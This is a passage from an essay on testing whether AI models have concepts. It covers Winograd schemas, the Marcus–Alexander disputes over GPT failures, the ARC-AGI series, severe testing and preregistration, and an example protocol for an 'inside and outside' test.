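Elazar and colleagues also looked for clues that people might miss. They deleted both objects from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asked the model to choose between the objects. It was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the fragments contained some clues.

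When the model got credit only for pairs in which it got both sentences right, its score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. A model that made errors at random would fall almost as far, to about 80.5%, because 0.897² ≈ 0.805. The drop is therefore little evidence that the model was using a shortcut.

They also argue that the model had learned from tens of thousands of similar sentences. Without that training, none of the models they tested did better than chance on pairs from WinoGrande, a newer set. But GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on a set of the original schemas without special training, although its training text had included some of the questions.

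WinoGrande was itself a replacement. In 2019 researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then removed those that a fairly simple AI method could solve. Models did much worse than people at first, but within about two years the best scored close to 90%, compared with 94% for people. WinoGrande contained fewer clues than the original test, but Kocijan and colleagues say its sentences often break the original rules. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded WinoGrande's sentences to make another test.

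In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, written with others, two of the original designers, Davis and Morgenstern, accept that they were wrong to think that a system that could solve the schemas would have common sense. They say they mistakenly assumed that a machine must solve the problems the way people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned of a problem early on, writing to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of problem.

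The designers still think AI systems lack reliable common sense, but they now cite other evidence, such as nonsensical answers from language models. They also doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense, and suggest longer tasks with free-form answers. Such tasks are harder to pass with a trick, but deciding what counts as passing is also more difficult.

### The disputes over GPT-2 and GPT-3

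In his essay on GPT-2, Marcus gave the model the beginnings of sentences to continue. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then another being added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For one cookie on each of four plates, its total was 24. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was evidence against the theory that a system can learn to understand the world from data with almost nothing built in. He also concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

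After GPT-3 came out later in 2020, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, put Marcus's questions into an imaginary conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had already found the same. He argued that sampling (collecting a model's outputs) can show that the model knows something but not that it doesn't.

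GPT-3 was trained to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation isn't always the correct answer to the question a tester has in mind. For example, Marcus counted it as an error when GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander replied that Americans who mention being fluent in a language rarely mean English. When he asked explicitly about the person's first language, a later version of GPT-3 answered "English".

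Gwern is right about a single failure, but the rule is too strong if it covers any number of failures, because then no result could count against the claim that a model has a concept either. If a model fails with many different prompts, including ones that make the question clear, it becomes less likely that the model has the concept. A success can also be luck if someone tried many prompts to get it.

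By then, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published new examples of failures. In one example from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Their supplement, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, lists 157 runs, which they scored as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

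The supplement also contains a real case of the search effect. Marcus and Davis first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. They left out the prompts that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of them, so nobody can work out how often the model failed. They disclosed this, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and advised against using the prompts as a benchmark. They had little choice but to run few tests, because OpenAI had not given them access and another researcher had to run the prompts for them.

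In 2022 Alexander retried some of the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3. By his count, it correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and 4.5 of six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones, and found no sign of this.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 prompts from the whole set, including those that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. They pointed out that someone who retests only old failures can find improvement but not decline. For instance, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

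Their scoring was strict, however. In one case, a diner has cold tomato soup and no spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, but Davis and Marcus scored the answer as a failure because it then mentioned a fork as an alternative. By 2023, GPT-4 had done much better on the published failures. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

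Marcus argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that the particular sentences had never mattered in themselves. He said that his criteria had not changed since he and Davis set them out in a 2019 book, and that models still made the same kinds of mistakes about physical objects, people and causes. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many.

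Marcus is right that a developer can fix an example without fixing the weakness behind it. But his bet was a poor test of whether GPT-4 had that weakness. If two people tried 300 prompts in a day on a model that was right 97% of the time, they would find about nine failures. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make absurd mistakes less often than GPT-3, but he didn't say how low the rate would have to be to change his mind. A better test would have specified that rate and how to choose new prompts.

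### The ARC-AGI series

The software engineer François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The table lists each version's stated target and some scores. The scores for the first two versions are from the best competition entries, which were much smaller systems than the leading commercial models.

| Version | Released | Stated target | Scores |
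|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Inferring a new rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% in 2020, 53.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Applying several rules or steps to the same kind of puzzle | 24% in 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring a game, modelling it, finding the goal and planning, all without instructions | 0.26% for leading models at launch, up to 99.9% by September 2026 |

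*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the third version, defends the earlier versions as measures of real progress. Making language models much larger between 2019 and 2024 barely improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. The first big improvement came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. The designers take this as evidence that reasoning, unlike size alone, gave models an ability to adapt to new problems.

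They also suspect that later models had a shortcut. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to the numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI, so the model had probably learned from many similar puzzles. This doesn't show how much the training raised its score. Beger and colleagues provide better evidence, because GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 dropped when they replaced the numbers with symbols.

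ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it. If only two in ten people can finish a game, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model lacks something people have. Many of the games were easier, though, and at least six of the ten people finished them.

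The AI figure measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, the scorers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model took, then square the result. A model that completed every level with five times as many actions as the baseline would score only 4%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model completed no levels or that it took far more actions than the baseline.

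GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the harness that kept its reasoning. Its score in the standard harness, which is closer to the launch conditions, was lower but still more than 100 times the best launch score of 0.50%.

These results refuted one of the designers' predictions. According to ARC Prize, they had expected before the launch that action efficiency would continue to distinguish people from AI. They thought an AI that solved a game might still need far more actions than a person. When its reasoning was kept, Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

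ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but others can test it on new games. If the explanation is right, models should usually either fail a level or finish it in about as many actions as people take.

### When a replacement is justified

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a similar problem in the history of science. When one prediction fails, scientists usually keep the theory's central claims and change some other assumption. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

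Two cases from astronomy illustrate the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated that planet should be. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

A critic who says a model passed a test by using a shortcut is also proposing a hidden cause, and should predict what else that shortcut would affect. If word associations explain a model's success on Winograd schemas, its scores should fall sharply on sentences without those associations. GPT-2's scores did, but those of the newer model that Elazar and colleagues tested did not. A critic could still blame another shortcut, but would need a new prediction to support that claim.

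Three conditions make a replacement justified:

1. Someone shows that the old test had a shortcut, using evidence other than the fact that a model passed.
2. The new test follows from the same definition of the concept.
3. The researchers publicly revise the claim that they based on the old test.

Suppose a model passes every drawing in a test of "inside and outside". The tester then notices that all the inside dots were slightly darker, and finds that the model's answers change with the shade. A new set of drawings with identical dots would be a fair replacement. If the tester found no such fault and switched to phrases such as "inside job", the new test would cover something the written specification excluded. The tester may study those phrases, but should first report that the original claim was wrong.

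| Replacement | Independent evidence of a shortcut | Same definition | Old claim revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, by WinoGrande | Yes, but it explains only a small part of the later scores | Yes, though many sentences break the original rules | Yes, two of the three original designers did so in 2022 |
| GPT-2 examples, by GPT-3 examples | No | Similar topics, but no stated range of cases | Partly: Marcus accepted that correct answers had become more likely |
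| ARC-AGI-2, by ARC-AGI-3 | Some, from the colour code | Same definition of general intelligence, but new abilities | Yes, the designers say that models now reason well on the older puzzles |

### The case for measuring a remaining gap

ARC Prize has a good reply to the charge that it keeps moving the goalposts. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Passing any finite set of games could not prove that a system has this ability, but failing to learn even one game that people learn easily would be good evidence that it doesn't. This definition therefore makes it reasonable to give failures more weight than passes.

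The stated purpose of the series is to measure the gap between current AI and that standard. A test that every leading model passes can no longer measure the gap, so the designers need a harder one. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3's designers also took a risk that many critics avoid by stating in the technical paper what would count as beating the test. A system had to match human efficiency on games it had never seen. When Astra did this, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had met that standard. The search effect is also less of a concern here than with examples chosen because models fail them, because the designers tried 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, mainly according to whether people could solve them. They also used early tests with AI to check the design.

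This is a strong defence of the series as a measure of progress, but a weaker one of any claim about what models lack. The overall score combines exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning, so a low score doesn't show which of them is missing. And if the designers can answer every success by saying that some gap remains, no result can refute that claim.

Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The difficulty of finding such tasks is therefore evidence of how large the gap between people and AI is. If the best model fails the designers' first idea for a game, the gap is probably large, but if they have to discard 1,000 ideas before finding one it fails, the gap is probably small. For each new version of the test, the designers could publish how many ideas they tried and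 how many of those the best models failed.

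## Fixing in advance what would refute the claim

A tester who decides what a result means only after seeing it can protect almost any claim. The tester can prevent this by writing down, before running the model, which results would refute the claim. This helps only if those results could realistically occur, because otherwise the tester risks little by promising to give up the claim.

### What makes a test severe

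The idea of a severe test comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, unless its battery is dead, because then it would be silent either way. Likewise, a task is a severe test of the claim "this model lacks concept C" only if a model with C would very probably pass it.

Mayo applies the requirement to the whole procedure, including how the tester chose the tasks and when they stopped testing. A failure on the only task a tester planned to run is therefore much better evidence than the same failure found at the end of a long search. A published plan lets readers tell which of these happened.

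Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. But a claim leads to a prediction only together with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, someone can always blame an assumption and keep the claim. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. For example, when a model fails a task, someone who thinks it has the concept can blame the prompt, and if it passes, someone who thinks it lacks the concept can say it used a shortcut.

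A plan can rule out some excuses for a failure, but not all of them. The tester lists the assumptions behind the task, such as "the model can see lines this thin", and checks each one separately. If the model passes the check for thin lines, they are no longer a plausible excuse for failing the task.

### Committing to a plan and to the items

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the rule for choosing items, the analysis and the pass mark before collecting any data. It stops testers from moving the pass mark or reporting only the most convenient of several analyses. The best evidence that this matters comes from psychology, where Anne Scheel and colleagues in 2021 compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which a journal accepts or rejects before the results exist. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the Registered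 Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

Preregistration is easier to cheat on with AI models than with people, because a tester can privately run a model in a few minutes and then register the result as a prediction. One safeguard is to register the plan before the model's release. Another is to generate the items with a program whose random starting number comes from a public event held after registration, such as a lottery draw.

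Held-out items, which the tester keeps private, and newly generated ones make it harder for a model to succeed from memory. This matters because some models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but failed on a misspelled version. Private items are no longer fully private once the tester has sent them to a company's model. A program can generate new items, as Mondorf and colleagues' program did for ConceptARC, but it can also build the same flaw into every item. For example, if it always puts the inside dot far from any line, a model could find the dot without having the concept. The tester should check that such simple rules do no better than guessing.

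The tester should also declare the full range of tasks that the claim covers and sample from all of it. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven coverage can be. It used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with an automatically written label. Across ten benchmarks, topics such as English football had heavy coverage, while 314 concepts, including some legal ones, didn't appear. A missing concept matters only if the benchmark should have covered it, which nobody can judge without a declared range.

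### Demand scales and measurement layouts

One way to declare a range is to state how much of each ability the tasks require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called ADeLe, which rates each item on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the written rating instructions to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

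For example, a false-belief story might rate 4 for reasoning about minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A tester who suspects that a model can't reason about beliefs could sample stories at levels 1 to 4 on the first scale and keep the other demands low. If the model passed at levels 1 and 2 but failed at 3 and 4, the tester would have found a limit to the ability rather than a missing concept.

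The scale for the amount of work separates an item's difficulty from its length. Ten easy sums in one item require no more mathematical ability than one easy sum, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake.

The main evidence for ADeLe is Zhou and colleagues' finding, from tests of 15 models, that its ratings predicted success on individual items better than methods that gave no explanation, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the April 2026 *Nature* study also explains why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason: their tests required very different levels of the same abilities. But accurate predictions don't show that each scale measures a single ability, and the scales are too broad to test for a concept as narrow as enclosure.

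A measurement layout is a statistical model of how several abilities combine to produce success on each kind of item. John Burden and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tried it on agents from a competition based on animal cognition, and on simulated agents taking tests of object permanence. A simple layout for dots and curves might assume that a model succeeds only if it both sees the line and applies the concept. Suppose it gives these results:

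| Question | Correct, thick lines | Correct, thin lines |
|---|---|---|
| Which dot is closest to the curve? | 95% | 60% |
| Which dot is inside the curve? | 90% | 57% |

To answer the first question, the model has to see the line but doesn't need the concept of enclosure. Dividing the second row by the first gives about 0.95 for both kinds of line, so the model applies the concept about 95% of the time when it can see the line. The low score of 57% therefore comes mostly from poor vision. If the second row had been 19% and 12%, the same calculation would have given 0.20, and a missing concept would have been much more plausible.

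A layout keeps a tester from blaming one ability for a failure that another caused, but the conclusions depend on the assumed structure. If an AI model processes one question more thoroughly than the other, the division between abilities is misleading. Zhou and colleagues add that layouts are hard to use on a large scale because experts have to build them and label the items by hand.

### Rival teams and the helper experiments

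People who disagree can also limit excuses by designing the test together. Before either side knows the result, they can agree on which version is fair and state what each side predicts. A long dispute about infants shows how much a result can depend on details that only an opponent would notice.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden climber with eyes, which tried and failed to get up a hill. In some scenes a "helper" pushed the climber up, and in others a "hinderer" pushed it down. When offered the two characters, most infants aged six and ten months reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. As a control, they replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then showed no preference, so a liking for upward movement could not explain the original result.

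Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after receiving help but not after the hinderer pushed it down. They suspected that infants just liked the bouncing, and tested this by changing when the climber bounced.

| When the climber bounced | Expected choice if infants prefer helpers | Expected choice if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
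|---|---|---|---|
| After help | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| After both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The original experiment used only the condition in the top row, where both explanations predict the same choice. The results in the other rows favour the bouncing explanation, though each row has only 16 infants.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, blamed an auxiliary factor. In the videos by Scarf and colleagues, the climber moved at a steady speed and its loose pupils often pointed downhill, so infants might not have realised that it wanted to reach the top. Hamlin showed new infants either the original videos or those by Scarf and colleagues. The climber bounced after receiving help in both sets, so the bouncing explanation predicted a preference for the helper in both. However, 20 of 24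 infants chose the helper after watching the original videos, and only 9 of 24 did after watching the other set. Hamlin's excuse was legitimate because it led to a prediction that could have failed.

In 2024, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a preregistered replication by 37 laboratories, found no preference for helpers. About 49% of the infants chose the helper, as expected from random choice. Hamlin helped lead the project, so it is harder to dismiss the result as the product of an unfair test by critics. If five in six infants really preferred helpers, as in Hamlin's 2015 sample, a study with hundreds of infants would almost never find an even split.

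The replication was therefore a severe test of a preference as strong as the one Hamlin had found. The paper concludes only that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, absent, or later to develop, which doesn't show that infants can't judge others. The researchers also had to exclude more than 400 of about 1,000 infants. The dispute has continued. UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* describes a later study in which Hamlin and others report a preference for helpful characters in five-day-old babies.

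There is still little evidence that joint design helps in AI testing, but it might have helped in the dispute over letter-string analogies. If the two groups had agreed beforehand on one counting task for GPT-4, each would have found it harder to dismiss the other's result.

### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell uses the helper experiments as a model for AI research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. She recommends six principles:

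1. **Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other beings.** A monkey that seems to be smiling happily may be terrified.
2. **Doubt every explanation, including your own.** Run control experiments to test other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. **Vary the test items.** Success on one version may not carry over to others.
4. **Be curious about mechanisms.** A score doesn't show how the model produced its answers.
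5. **Distinguish performance from competence.**
6. **Study the types of failure, and value negative results.**

For the sixth principle, she cites a finding that GPT-4 made more errors on a task whose correct output was unlikely text than on an equivalent task whose correct output was likelier. She also says that AI conferences often dismiss replications as "incremental", which discourages the kind of exchange that took place over the infant studies.

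The six principles help a tester design and interpret experiments, but none requires a commitment beforehand, so a tester could follow them all and still choose the pass mark after seeing the scores. The second principle works best with preregistration, because an explanation is easier to doubt if its author has said what would count against it.

### A public bet on image models

A public bet forces both sides to agree on terms and gives each a reason to look for loopholes. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would soon be able to combine the parts of a scene correctly. DALL-E 2, the leading model at the time, often mixed them up. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that such systems lacked an internal model of the world.

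They agreed on five prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had an image that was right "in every particular". If the two disagreed, Gwern Branwen would decide.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts, although he had replaced the people in them with robots because Imagen would not draw people. Readers objected. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI outputs, then asked ten of its workers to grade the images. They clearly accepted the images for only one prompt, a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and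 none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the later results. In January 2024, DALL-E 3 succeeded on two of the five prompts by Surge AI's count. In June 2025, ChatGPT's image generator succeeded on all five on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet.

Without the fixed terms, Alexander could have kept his early victory, or Vitor could have demanded harder prompts in 2025. But the terms left room for argument about what counted as correct. In December 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander gave Imagen 3 images from that month three. Even in the final round, Gwern had to decide whether a ball in a yellow-tinted picture was red.

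The terms were also generous to Alexander, as Vitor later said in a comment on Marcus's blog. If a model gets a scene right in one image out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct image in ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. It would then succeed on at least three of the five prompts about 77% of the time. Alexander could therefore have won the bet with a model that usually gets the scene wrong, although the 2025 results were much better than the terms required.

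Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that the result shows the model has mastered combining parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on similar scenes. Marcus quickly found new prompts that the model got wrong, such as one for a stage with a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander also reported that the model failed on a harder prompt of his own. Marcus's examples show that the model had not mastered the skill, but he was looking for failures, so they don't show how often it failed.

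Using new prompts would have addressed part of this objection. The two sides could have listed 20 styles, 20 places, 20 characters and 20 objects in 2022, then drawn random combinations on the day they settled the bet. They could also have stated in advance what each would conclude from the result. Neither side had agreed that the $100 bet would settle whether image models have a model of the world.

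Marcus has since predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. As in his earlier offer of a bet on GPT-4, he didn't specify a failure rate that would prove him wrong.

### A protocol for "inside and outside"

The short protocol below combines these methods to test the claim that a model lacks the concept of inside and outside for drawings. The tester publishes the protocol before running the model.

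| Part | What the tester fixes |
|---|---|
| Definition | A dot is inside a closed curve if every path from the dot to the edge of the picture crosses the curve |
| Items | 20 new drawings with different kinds of curves, each with four labelled dots, exactly one of them inside; the inside dot is nearest the centre in only five drawings |
| Human check | 30 adults try the drawings first, and the tester replaces any that more than three get wrong |
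| Control task | The same drawings, with the question "Which dot is closest to the curve?"; the model must get at least 16 right |
| Permitted aids | Each drawing as both an image and a grid of characters, the highest reasoning setting and written notes, but no code |
| Attempts | One per drawing, each in a new conversation; repeats only after a software fault |
| Pass mark | 12 of 20; the tester withdraws the claim if the model reaches it |
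| Retirement | Replace the drawings after publication, after a leak, or if someone demonstrates a shortcut; keep the definition and the old results |

The protocol bans code because a program could solve part of a task that is meant to require the concept. The tester can run a condition with code and report it separately. The protocol also needs a rule for empty and unfinished answers. For example, if there are more than two, the tester could raise the answer limit and start again with new drawings.

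The pass mark of 12 separates guessing from reliable success. A model that guesses among four dots is right 25% of the time, so its chance of passing is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{20-k} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about once in 1,000 tries. A model that is right 90% of the time would score below 12 only about six times in 100,000. If a model with the concept would be at least that accurate, the test is severe.

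The 90% figure is an assumption that the human check and the control task support but can't prove. If some unnoticed difficulty reduced the accuracy of a model with the concept to 60%, the model would miss the pass mark about 40% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of model would get each range of scores.

| Score | Guessing, 25% accuracy | 60% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
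| 0–8 | 95.9% | 5.7% | Almost never |
| 9–11 | 4.0% | 34.8% | 0.006% |
| 12–15 | 0.09% | 54.5% | 4.3% |
| 16–20 | Almost never | 5.1% | 95.7% |

A score of 8 or less supports the claim if the model passed the control task. A score of 16 or more is strong evidence that the model can reliably tell inside from outside in such drawings. A score from 9 to 15 most likely means that the model is neither guessing nor reliable. It may have a rule that works only for simple curves, or an auxiliary factor may be causing many errors.

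The pass mark still matters within that range. A score of 9 to 11 doesn't refute the claim but gives it little support. A score of 12 to 15 refutes the claim as registered but doesn't show that the model has fully grasped the concept. In either case, the tester should run one more set of 20 new drawings, report both scores and check whether the errors share a feature, such as a winding curve. The plan should allow only one extra set, because otherwise the tester could keep adding sets until a score suited them.

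The limit of one attempt per drawing is just as important. If the tester counted a drawing as correct when any of three attempts was right, a model that made a new guess each time would get about 58% of the drawings right and pass about half the time.

These calculations also assume that the 20 answers are independent. Suppose the tester makes only four drawings and recolours each to get five versions. If the model gets either all five versions of a drawing right or all five wrong, the test effectively has four items. A guessing model would then pass about 5% of the time, and a model with 90% accuracy would fail about 5% of the time. Both errors are far more common than in the original calculation.

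The tester should vary the shape of the curve, the thickness of the line and the positions of the dots separately, so that fewer drawings share a template. If some still do, the tester should count each template as one item and recalculate the pass mark before running the model. The results cover only drawings, so a broader claim about the concept needs a second set of 20 items about containers in stories, with its own control task.
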